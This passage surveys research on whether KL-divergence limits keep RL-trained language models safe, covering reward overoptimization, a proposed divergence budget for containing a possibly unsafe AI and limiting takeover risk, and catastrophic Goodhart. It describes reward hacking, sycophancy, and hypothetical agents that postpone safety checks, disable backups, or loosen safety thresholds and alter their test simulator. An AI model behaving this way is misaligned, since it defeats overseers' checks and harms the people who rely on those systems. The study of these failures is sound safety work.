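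The bound is more reassuring when the divergence is very small. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) proves a version that gives a minimum for a behaviour's probability under the reference, based on its probability under the policy. If a behaviour has probability a under the policy, and the total divergence is at most a nats, then it has probability at least a/e² under the reference. For example, if a behaviour makes up 1 percent of the policy's outputs and the total divergence is 0.01 nats, it must make up at least one in 740 of the reference's outputs.

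Under Pinsker's inequality, another common tool, no event's probability can change by more than the square root of half the divergence. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses this inequality to bound the chance of harmful outputs. At 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows a change of up to 10 percentage points, while the class bound keeps a one-in-a-million behaviour below 0.3 percent. At 10 nats, Pinsker's limit is 2.2, which rules nothing out because a probability can't change by more than 1.

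### Per-token and total divergence

The figures above are for complete outputs. Divergence adds up over tokens, so a small rate per token can become a large total. At 0.01 nats per token, the two models look almost identical at each step. For example, a choice that the reference makes at even odds might go 57 to 43. But that rate adds up to 1 nat over 100 tokens, 10 nats over 1,000 and 100 nats over 10,000, so the last three columns of the table also show what it permits as outputs get longer. A behaviour with a reference probability of e^−100 can reach 1 percent in outputs of 100 tokens and become certain by 10,000.

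*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026), a method for stopping language models from reproducing copyrighted books, keeps such an account during generation. It combines a "risky" model trained on text of all kinds with a weaker "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, it mixes their predictions, staying as close to the risky model as a budget of divergence from the safe model allows. The total budget is a per-token allowance multiplied by the maximum length.

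A fixed allowance for every token was wasteful, because the two models' predictions are similar for most tokens and very different for a few. He and colleagues therefore let the system carry unused allowance forward to later tokens. With an allowance of 0.01 nats per token, 5,000 tokens with matching predictions would leave 50 nats for the next one, enough to force a token to which the safe model gives a probability of e^−50. The limit on total divergence still holds. Across six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75 percent of the measured gap in copying between the risky model and the safe one, and the text stayed nearly as fluent and factual as the risky model's.

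In ordinary reinforcement learning, divergence is also uneven across a response. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared trained models with their pretrained versions on mathematics problems and found that the divergence was largest in the opening tokens and fell sharply afterwards. A per-token average hides this pattern. Suppose a policy always begins with an opening that the reference uses one time in a thousand, then follows the reference for the rest of a 10,000-token answer. Its total divergence is 6.9 nats, but the average is only 0.0007 nats per token.

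### Improbable strings and improbable classes

If the tokens of an ordinary text each have a typical probability of one in five, a passage of 63 tokens has a probability below e^−100. The reference model generates passages this improbable whenever someone runs it, at zero divergence.

The divergence needed to make a behaviour certain depends on its total probability over all the wordings in which it could appear. Similarly, a lottery win isn't suspicious just because the winning ticket had very long odds, but it is suspicious if the winner is one of the organizer's relatives, a small class that one could have named before the draw. A threat can take thousands of forms, each extremely unlikely, and the reference can still produce some threat once in a thousand times. Making threats certain then requires a divergence of 6.9 nats, and keeping the usual variety of wording adds nothing to this.

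Someone still has to decide which outputs to group together. A command that deletes some files belongs to the common class of file deletions and may also belong to the very rare class of commands that destroy a hospital's only backups. The bound is valid for both classes, but only the rare one is much help in judging whether the policy has become dangerous.

For simple tasks, researchers can define the classes in advance and measure them. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, studied a model that had to choose which of eight safety tests, or which of twelve checkpoints in a physics solution, should come next. A parser reduced each reply to the choice it expressed. They measured how often the untrained model made each choice, then applied the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to the choices instead of the texts. The predicted changes in frequency from training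 correlated with the observed changes at 0.76 and 0.89. So the formula can predict fairly well how training changes the frequency of whole classes of behaviour, at least when there are few classes and all are common enough to measure.

### Rare results from likely steps

A class of outputs can be rare even if none of its steps is unusual. Imagine a software agent that chooses forty times during a job whether to run a safety check or postpone it. The reference model postpones half the time, since there is often a good reason to. If these decisions are independent, the reference model postpones all forty checks in about one in a trillion jobs. A policy that always postpones diverges from the reference model by 0.69 nats per decision, or 27.7 nats in total.

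A quantilizer that selects each step separately can also produce a sequence that is improbable overall, even though each step is likely. A commenter on the forum post *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* warned that the result could be an unaligned intelligence that acts by "picking human-like behaviors that serve its purposes".

The figure of 27.7 nats also assumes that the reference's decisions are independent. A language model's usually aren't, because it predicts each step from the ones before. Suppose one in a thousand of the agents in its training data never runs the check, while the others decide at random. After ten postponements in a row, a good predictor will give about equal probability to the two kinds of agent. After twenty, it will give another postponement a probability above 99.9 percent, so the policy can keep postponing with almost no further divergence. The whole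 sequence now requires only 6.9 nats, nearly all of it in the first ten or so decisions. Behaviour that seems to need a long series of deviations may therefore need only enough of them to make the rest predictable. This may have happened in an experiment from *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), in which a model playing a teacher learned to fall silent.

There is evidence from reasoning models that a few locally plausible choices can change a whole result. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared a 32-billion-parameter pretrained model with two versions that had learned mathematics through RLVR. The next-token predictions of the more tightly constrained version, SimpleRL, barely differed from the pretrained model's at more than 98 percent of positions. For the other version, which had no KL penalty, the figure was still above 83 percent. (The team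 used a symmetric relative of KL divergence, so its measurements don't convert directly into nats.)

The team then let the pretrained model write answers to competition problems, but took the next token from SimpleRL wherever the two models' predictions differed enough. Changing about 38 tokens per answer, fewer than 4 percent, raised the pretrained model's accuracy from about 8 percent to SimpleRL's 25 percent. In the opposite experiment, about 29 tokens from the pretrained model lowered SimpleRL's accuracy to 8 percent. At the positions where the two models differed most, SimpleRL's most likely token was among the pretrained model's top three more than 90 percent of the time, so accuracy changed a lot even though most of the individual choices were already likely under the pretrained model.

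### Limiting impact by limiting divergence

*To limit impact, limit KL divergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using a divergence budget to contain a powerful AI whose safety is unknown. A developer would run the AI beside a weaker model believed to be harmless, with both choosing from the same set of tokens. At each step, a rule would mix their probabilities, giving the powerful model as much weight as possible while keeping the mixture within a fixed divergence from the harmless model. Anchored decoding uses the same kind of mechanism, but the aim here is to limit the AI's effect on the world.

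The proposal relies on a lemma, which assumes that the AI affects the future only through its output. The future then depends on the output in the same way whichever system wrote it, so the data processing inequality applies. Passing two distributions through the same process cannot increase their divergence, so the divergence between the two distributions over futures is no larger than the divergence between the outputs. The class bound can then be applied to the set of futures in which the AI has taken over. This doesn't require understanding how a takeover would work, as human review would.

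The post acknowledges that the resulting guarantee is weak. The permitted chance of catastrophe rises roughly in proportion to the budget and falls only with the logarithm of how rare catastrophe is under the harmless model. If that model would cause a takeover one time in a million, a 10-nat budget guarantees only that the combined system will do so less than 77 percent of the time. The post concludes that security measures that work against the weaker model may not work against the stronger one.

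Raising the divergence limit also brings diminishing increases in the maximum average reward. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives that when rewards are light-tailed, meaning that extreme scores are very rare, the average reward can exceed the reference's by at most the square root of 2σ² times the divergence, where σ measures the spread of the rewards under the reference. Going from 2.5 to 10 nats doubles this maximum gain, from 2.2σ to 4.5σ. The same change quadruples the maximum chance of a catastrophe with a reference probability of e^−100, from 2.6 to 10 percent, which favours keeping the limit small.

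Even a very small limit on divergence can be too loose when the reference model is uncertain. The post gives the example of a doctor who asks which of two drugs a patient should receive. The answer carries one bit of information, or 0.69 nats, however many words it takes. This helps explain why the post measures divergence from a second, harmless model instead of counting the bits that leave the system, since ordinary wording then adds nothing to the total. But if the harmless model is evenly split between the drugs, a limit of 0.69 nats allows the system to recommend the wrong one every time.

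A commenter on the post objected that even if the safe model has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of stabbing him in the face, the penalty is just the logarithm of a trillion, or 27.6 nats. The divergence limit for a long output can easily allow that much. He suggested restricting the powerful model to the safe model's most likely actions, up to a cumulative 98 percent. This rule would block many single actions that the safe model almost never takes, but it would not stop the agent that postpones all forty checks, because every postponement is among the most likely actions. It also doesn't reliably exclude an unlikely action when there are many alternatives. With 200 equally likely actions, for example, it would remove only four.

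A further objection is that a KL limit can protect against random error but not against an optimizer, which can concentrate the change where it matters. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, consider a model whose average divergence from a safe model is limited. They also assume that the logarithm of the probability ratio between the two models is close to its average for nearly all of the model's outputs, so that the divergence is spread evenly. Apart from a small allowance for exceptional outputs, a 10-nat limit then multiplies the probability of any class of outputs by only about e^10, or 22,000, so a behaviour with probability e^−100 would stay near e^−90. Without that assumption, an optimizer that used all 10 nats on that behaviour could raise its probability to about 10 percent.

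An optimizer doesn't have to be malicious to do this. Reinforcement learning moves probability to whatever earns reward, and the swapped tokens in *Sparse but Critical* suggest that it can find the few choices that determine the result. Every policy known to be safe may also have an unsafe one within any budget large enough to be useful, since all the danger could come from a small part of the policy. Anchored decoding doesn't settle the matter, because nobody had trained its risky model to get copied text past the budget.

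### How rare the reference must make a harm

The class bound can also be used to find how rarely the reference model must cause a harm for a given budget to keep that harm rare. To guarantee that a policy with a budget of 0.1 nats causes the harm in less than 1 percent of outputs, the reference must cause it less than once in about six million outputs. For the same guarantee, the reference probability must be below e^−105 with a budget of 1 nat and below e^−1005 with 10 nats.

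No amount of sampling could confirm such numbers. If someone drew a billion outputs from the reference model and never saw the harm, they could be 95 percent confident that its probability was below about three in a billion. A KL budget of 10 nats could still raise a probability of three in a billion to 54 percent.

For some harms, there are other reasons to believe that the probability is small enough. Vyas and colleagues expect the chance that a model reproduces a text it has never seen to shrink exponentially with the text's length. If each token of a copyrighted passage has a probability of one in five under the safe model, a passage longer than 625 tokens has a probability below e^−1005. A 10-nat limit on the divergence then keeps verbatim copying of the passage below 1 percent, unless the prompt already contains it. Copying is an unusually favourable case because the harm consists of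 one long, specific string, whereas a dangerous instruction can be short and take many forms.

The budget must also cover all the change since the original reference. Song and Zhu replaced the reference with the latest policy after each of eight rounds of training. With their β of 0.375, if one choice earned one more point of reward than another, ideal training would multiply its probability relative to the other by 14 in each round, and by about 1.8 billion over all eight. Real training moved their models much less, with a factor of about 1,100 in the safety-test task.

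A low divergence on the training prompts does not establish a low divergence on other prompts, either. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on a series of tasks. The standard penalty, which compares the policy with the reference only on prompts from the current task, did not stop the models from losing skills learned on earlier tasks. Training could in principle also produce harmful behaviour on prompts where nobody measures the divergence.

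Whether a reference model makes catastrophe rare enough may depend on how capable it is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that catastrophe comes from competence. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. An agent acting at random would struggle even to get a change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. A highly capable agent rewarded for fewer outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alter the simulator that tests its code. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, keeping a policy close enough to an ignorant but harmless reference can make it more useful than the reference, even with a flawed reward. They add that the same constraint limits how much value the system can produce. A reference that cannot carry out a complicated plan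 makes both disastrous and valuable plans improbable, and adopting either kind requires a KL divergence of ln(1/p), where p is the plan's probability under the reference.

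## Does staying close keep outputs where the reward is accurate?

The safety argument assumes that reward models are reliable on outputs that resemble the reference model's. This is reasonable to expect because reward models usually learn from comparisons between the reference's own samples. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows that if, on the reference's outputs, a reward model's mean squared error is at most 20 percent of the variance in true utility, its scores have a correlation of at least 0.8 with true utility on those outputs.

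The result does not extend to outputs that the reference rarely produces, where a rule that worked in training may fail. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. Such a rule may do little damage when few replies contain apologies, but a policy can exploit it by apologizing in every reply.

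A reward model can be accurate on average, even on the reference model's own outputs, and still lead an optimizer to select outputs it scores wrongly. Suppose it scores 499 of every 500 outputs correctly and gives the remaining one a higher score than all the others. Its accuracy is 99.8 percent, but best-of-1,000 sampling will return a wrongly scored output 86 percent of the time, at a divergence of only 5.9 nats from the reference.

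The reward may also overrate outputs that look ordinary. In *Over Optimization*, Lambert cites how OpenAI's GPT-4o, after an April 2025 update, told a user who felt like "god" and a "prophet" that this was "incredibly powerful". Lambert notes that preference data that overweights supportive replies can reinforce this behaviour. Flattery is common in human text, so a model doesn't have to move far from its reference to produce it.

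### The overoptimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can move before the errors outweigh the improvement, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which they called the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

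The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and set the reference's average score to zero. Then these curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: d · (g − h·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (g − h · ln d)

The constant g describes the early gain, and h how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. With g at 1 and h at 0.2, for example, best-of-n would reach its highest gold score at 6.25 nats and would be no better than the reference at 25 nats. The second divergence is always four times the first for best-of-n, and e², or about 7.4, times the first for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data that stopped at 6 nats, and it later predicted the scores up to 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the reference, where its slope would be infinite.

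One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten samples, a small proxy picked "A sponge". From a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Both answers were samples from the reference model, so the proxy's error was on text that the reference model ordinarily produces. From 30,000 samples, the proxy picked a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge, so the gold model is evidently fallible too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

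If a proxy's errors are independent of true utility, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread, an output that scores four points above average will on average be two points above average in true utility. Selecting for higher scores then still improves outputs, but by less than the scores indicate. The gold score can fall only if the errors don't fit this model. Gao and colleagues suspect that the main cause of the fall is the shift away from the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, a proxy may reward length even where extra words no longer help.

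Larger proxies withstood more optimization. In the reinforcement learning runs, g was about the same for every proxy size, and h fell smoothly as the proxies grew. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't improve the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons did.

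Policy size mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the smaller one and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

The curves partly support the safety argument because, within some range of the reference, a higher proxy score also meant a higher gold score. But the width of that range depended on the proxy and the method. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a divergence budget that is safe for one could be too small or too large for the other. Ordinary training also has no gold model to show when performance has peaked.

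### An explicit penalty or an early stop

The reinforcement learning runs behind these curves had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, with a proxy and a policy of 1.2 billion parameters each, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient β. At a given divergence, a penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so the curves of gold score against divergence overlapped for different values of β. The penalty only determined where on the curve a run settled, and a developer could have reached the same point by stopping an unpenalized run early.

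In this experiment, the gap between proxy and gold scores was larger with a KL penalty than without one. This may be because the best policy under a KL penalty has the highest possible proxy reward for its divergence. The penalty therefore favours changes that earn the most proxy reward per nat, and some of those changes exploit the proxy's errors.

A reader later asked the researchers whether they had quantified the equivalence with early stopping, which was hard to judge from the plots. They had only observed that the curves overlapped. They had found the result sensitive to training settings and were less confident in it than in the rest of the paper. The reader also asked whether a penalized model and an early-stopped model at the same distance from the reference were close to each other. The researchers had no data at hand on this, so two models with the same gold score and the same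 divergence may have learned quite different behaviour.

PPO also limits each update, which slows the total drift and complicates the comparison. Gao and colleagues did not know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Lambert says that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence, which contradicts their main finding, but he gives no measurement. If Gao and colleagues are right, a penalty controls how far a policy moves without improving the direction it moves in.

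### Newer reward models

The same pattern appears with methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, using GPT-4 to judge quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

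Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from the reference, then either selected among them by proxy score or reweighted them as an ideal KL penalty would. The best gold score they could reach rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99 percent of the variation, though a plain logarithm did almost as well.

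They also prove a limit for a simplified case, in which the utilities of different responses are independent and normally distributed. The average gain over the reference is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the spread of the utilities, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget adds nothing to the possible gain and gives the policy more room to exploit errors. If p is 1 percent, 300,000 comparisons justify a budget of about 8.7 nats, and ten times as many would justify only 2.3 nats more. The assumption of normal distributions excludes extreme errors, which can do great damage even at a small divergence. The experiments also involved no human judgements and no policy trained with reinforcement learning.

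A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it will train a policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports experiments with reward models that were language models comparing short stories. Some gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of human-written stories. But when each kind was used to train policies on fresh samples from those policies, the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, according to the gold judge's ratings. The two kinds of judge had also been trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference.

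Training a policy with one reasoning judge also worked better when the judge's accuracy was 79.2 percent than after further training had raised it to 82.3 percent. In another run, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge reached at the same step.

Raychev and colleagues also found that weaker regularization gave better results across the range they tested. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from under 400 to over 1,100. Stronger regularization had apparently kept the policy from improving further. But these ratings come from a judge whose reliability on optimized stories is unknown. At the peak of one highly rated run, 94 percent of the stories began with the same line. When a different model compared some of the best stories from each kind of judge, it preferred the verdict-only judges'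 stories in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to even to confirm their advantage.

A small KL divergence in a training log can also be misleading. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a legal reasoning model early in training. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. The logged divergence at step 45 was only 0.007 nats. If that were the total for a whole answer, Pinsker's inequality would limit the change in accuracy between the two steps to about 8 percentage points on the prompts where the researchers measured the divergence. Accuracy fell by 17 points, so the figure may be an average per token, which could add up to a few nats over a long answer. Some of the fall may also be chance, because there were so few questions. By the end of training, the model's answers were longer, contained more citations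 and legal phrases, and were much less accurate.

Rising overall performance can also hide a growing error. In *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots that learned from visual rewards, task success rose while one kind of failure became more common. Evaluations of the reward model masked its errors on the cases that optimization made more frequent.

Developers can retrain the reward model on the policy's new outputs. Under Gao's formula, splitting a distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add h · d · ln k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining. Developers can also combine several reward models, but *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) notes that models that share their pretraining tend to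 make the same mistakes.

### Close actions and distant outcomes

All these experiments with text score an output as soon as the model has written it. When a model acts on the world, each action also changes the situation in which it takes the next one. Laidlaw and colleagues object that a penalty on differences in actions can miss this effect. In one of their examples, a policy chooses insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. True utility is the patient's health, but the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin. A policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy takes similar actions, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

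They propose to penalize differences in the states that a policy visits. A state is the condition of the environment at one moment, such as the patient's glucose level. The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of time it spends in each state and taking each action there, with later steps counting for less. Suppose the proxy has correlation r with true utility over the states and actions of the reference policy. Measure the gains in proxy reward and in true utility over the reference in standard deviations, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. Then

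true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

With r at 0.8 and the χ² divergence at 1, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375 when the proxy gain is 0.9. If the proxy gain is only 0.5, the bound allows a small loss. This result makes precise the claim that staying close keeps the reward trustworthy, but it requires closeness in states as well as actions, measured by χ² divergence instead of KL.

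Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on the average divergence between action probabilities cannot provide such a guarantee in general. In their counterexample, the reference has a small probability at each step of leaving a good state for a bad one, from which it cannot return. If that probability is 1 percent and the proxy wrongly rewards leaving, a policy that leaves with probability 2 percent diverges by only 0.004 nats per step but spends a third less time in the good state.

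This is compatible with the earlier result that outcomes cannot diverge by more than the outputs that cause them, because that result is about the total divergence over an episode, while the penalty here averages over steps. For a chatbot that only writes text, KL penalties on actions and on states are equivalent, because each state is the text so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. The objection therefore applies mainly to agents that use tools or interact with an environment over many steps.

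Suppose an agent maintains a company's server. The reference model writes its status report in verse one time in a million and switches off the nightly backups one time in a thousand. Making the verse certain requires a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, while making the loss of backups certain requires 6.9. By this measure the verse is twice as large a change, but it is novel only because the reference gives it a low probability, and it leaves the server unchanged. Once the backups are off, the agent may go back to issuing the same commands as the reference, but the next disk failure will destroy data that the company could otherwise have recovered. The command to stop the backups is short and familiar, but it can create a situation that no evaluator has learned to assess.

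If a state consists of the server's settings, a penalty on states alone ignores the verse. If the backups are off all the time instead of a thousandth of the time, the KL divergence between the state distributions is 6.9 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 999. Someone still has to decide what counts as a state, because if it includes the status reports, the penalty for the verse becomes large again.

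Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five tasks. In the traffic task, the proxy was the average speed of all cars, and an unrestrained policy raised it by parking a car on a motorway ramp so that nobody behind it could merge. In the pandemic task, the proxy left out the political damage caused by restrictions. A robot that had to water tomatoes could instead stand in a sprinkler, where all the plants appeared watered. The chat task used a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better.

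| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
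| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

The difference is clearest in the glucose task. Penalties on actions prevented disaster but left the policy no better than the reference, while penalties on states and actions together achieved most of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the combined penalties achieved only a small part of that improvement. In the traffic task, penalties on actions already worked well, and a chi-squared penalty on states alone did worse than either penalty on actions.

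These results use the best coefficient for each method, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward. A developer who doesn't know it could easily choose a bad coefficient. In the traffic task, lowering the coefficient of the KL penalty on actions from 0.00025 to 0.0001 reduced the true reward from −1.33 to −45.72. In the chat task, even the best KL coefficient was unreliable. In one of five runs, a separate judge preferred the trained model's replies to the reference model's only 12 percent of the time. With the chi-squared penalty, the judge preferred the trained model's replies 52 to 54 percent of the time in every run.

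A penalty on states is also harder to compute. Laidlaw and colleagues ran both policies in the simulator and trained another network to tell their states apart, which let them estimate how much more likely each state was under the new policy. Developers of an agent that works on real systems would need a similar record of where the reference model's actions lead. It would contain few examples of rare accidents and would miss any harm that appeared only after the recording stopped.

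## What happens when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed?

A small KL divergence limits how far a policy's average reward can rise only if extreme rewards are rare enough under the reference model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that otherwise a policy can earn an enormous average reward with almost no divergence and still be no more useful than the reference model.

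They write the proxy reward U as the sum of the true utility V and an error X:

U = V + X

The result depends on how often the reference model produces outputs with very large errors. Write F̄(x) for the probability that a quantity exceeds x. The quantity is heavy-tailed if F̄(x) falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(sx) · F̄(x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive s. Financial returns are a standard example. A normal distribution is light-tailed, and the probability of a value more than ten standard deviations above the average is about 10^−23. If F̄(x) = x^−3, a value above 10 occurs one time in a thousand.

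### A high average reward for almost no divergence

The proof constructs a suitable policy from a threshold t and a constant c smaller than t. The policy multiplies the probability of every output with a reward above t by the same factor, so that these probabilities total c/t, and scales down the probabilities of all other outputs evenly. The outputs above t have an average reward of more than t, so they contribute more than (c/t) · t = c to the policy's average reward, however high t is.

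Outputs with rewards above t form a class, and the policy changes only the total probability of that class. The divergence is therefore exactly the minimum for such a change:

KL = (c/t) · ln [ (c/t) / F̄(t) ] + (1 − c/t) · ln [ (1 − c/t) / (1 − F̄(t)) ]

The second part goes to zero as t grows. The first part does too, because it is less than (c/t) · ln(1/F̄(t)), and with a heavy tail ln(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than t. Raising the threshold makes the extreme outputs rarer, but the penalty depends only on the logarithm of their rarity, while their reward rises at least in proportion to t.

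Suppose that a pretrained model's rewards start at 1 and exceed x with probability x^−3, a Pareto distribution with an average of 1.5. A new policy raises the probability of a reward above a threshold t to c/t, with c = 10. If t is 1,000, that probability rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred, and the policy's KL divergence from the pretrained model is 0.15 nats. If t is 1,000,000, the probability rises from 10^−18 to one in 100,000, and the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The average reward rises by about 15 in both cases, because outputs above the threshold score 1.5t on average. A larger c would give a larger increase, and a high enough t would still keep the divergence small.

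When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, the KL-penalized objective has no best policy for any value of β. The formula for the optimum does not apply because it divides by a total, Z, that is infinite.

The construction fails when the reward is normally distributed, because ln(1/F̄(t)) then grows roughly as t²/2, so the divergence is about ct/2 and rises with the threshold t. Any policy that raises the average of a standard normal reward by 10 must have a divergence of at least 50 nats. For a normal reward with the same standard deviation as the Pareto example, a gain of 15 would require 150 nats.

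These figures follow from the square-root bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, which limits the gain to σ · √(2 · KL) when a reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Other light-tailed rewards can exceed this bound. For an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 requires only 7.6 nats, while the bound implies at least 50. For all light-tailed rewards, Kwa and colleagues prove the weaker result that the gain goes to zero as the divergence does.

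The same construction works for text, because the reward depends only on the finished text. One can choose the probabilities of complete texts, then derive the next-token probabilities that produce them. A language model with these next-token probabilities has the same small divergence. Kwa and colleagues add that a KL penalty on the states an agent visits has the same weakness.

A language model with a maximum output length has finitely many possible outputs, so its reward has a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. The theorem is still a good guide if the rewards follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very high values. In the first Pareto case, the pattern would have to hold up to rewards of several thousand.

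### What happens to true utility

If the true utility is light-tailed, a small divergence also limits how much it can change. For example, if utility is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a policy with a divergence of 0.15 nats can raise or lower average utility by at most 0.55, and one with a divergence of 0.0003 nats by at most 0.024. Nearly all of the 15-point rise in proxy reward must then be error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. "Catastrophic" here means that the optimization achieves nothing, even if the policy does little harm.

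Great harm becomes possible when losses are heavy-tailed too. If they exceed x with probability x^−3, the Pareto calculation also applies to them, and a divergence of 0.0003 nats is enough to add 15 to the average loss. Under a forum post on the result, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a reader asked what happens to utility when both it and the error are heavy-tailed. One of the researchers replied that utility could be anything, since the divergence hardly restricts the average of a heavy-tailed quantity. This is a more serious problem for the safety argument than wasted optimization, because the penalty was supposed to make rare accidents that are far worse than ordinary ones unlikely.

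### Independent and dependent errors

The results are much better when error and utility are independent and both light-tailed. If utility also has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the best policy's average utility without bound. This is because the best policy multiplies each output's probability by exp(U/β), where U is the reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Since U is the sum of utility V and error X, this factor equals exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). When V and X are independent, the exp(X/β) factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so utility is distributed as if the reward contained no error.

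The error still uses up divergence without raising utility. Suppose utility has a standard deviation of 1, the error has a standard deviation of 2, and β is 0.5. The best policy raises average utility by 2 and average error by 8, with a total divergence of 10 nats. Training on true utility alone would have raised average utility by the same amount with a divergence of 2 nats.

Kwa and colleagues found the same difference between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors in another model of optimization, which picks at random among the reference model's outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, much as a quantilizer does. The result assumes independent errors and slightly stronger conditions on the tails. As the threshold rises, the average utility of the selected outputs returns to the reference model's average if the error is heavy-tailed, but grows without limit if it is light-tailed.

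The difference comes from how much utility helps an output pass the threshold. If the error has the Pareto tail and the threshold is 1,000, an output with a utility of 2 is only 0.6 percent more likely to pass than one with a utility of zero. Almost every output that passes does so because of a huge error, so selection hardly favours better outputs. If the error is standard normal and the threshold is 10, the same difference in utility makes an output about 80 million times more likely to pass. A quantilizer's limit on expected harm does not depend on the tails of the error, but heavy tails can make its selection useless.

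Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n sampling by drawing up to 65,536 pairs of utility and error and keeping the pair with the highest sum. The standard deviation of utility was usually twice that of the error. With normal errors, utility kept rising with n. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, utility rose and then fell, and in five of six combinations the fall began between 100 and 1,000 samples, or roughly 4 to 6 nats of KL divergence. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose variance is infinite, selection never improved utility noticeably.

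El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reached a similar conclusion by studying how the correlation between a goal and a measure changes as someone optimizes the measure. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Which form occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure.

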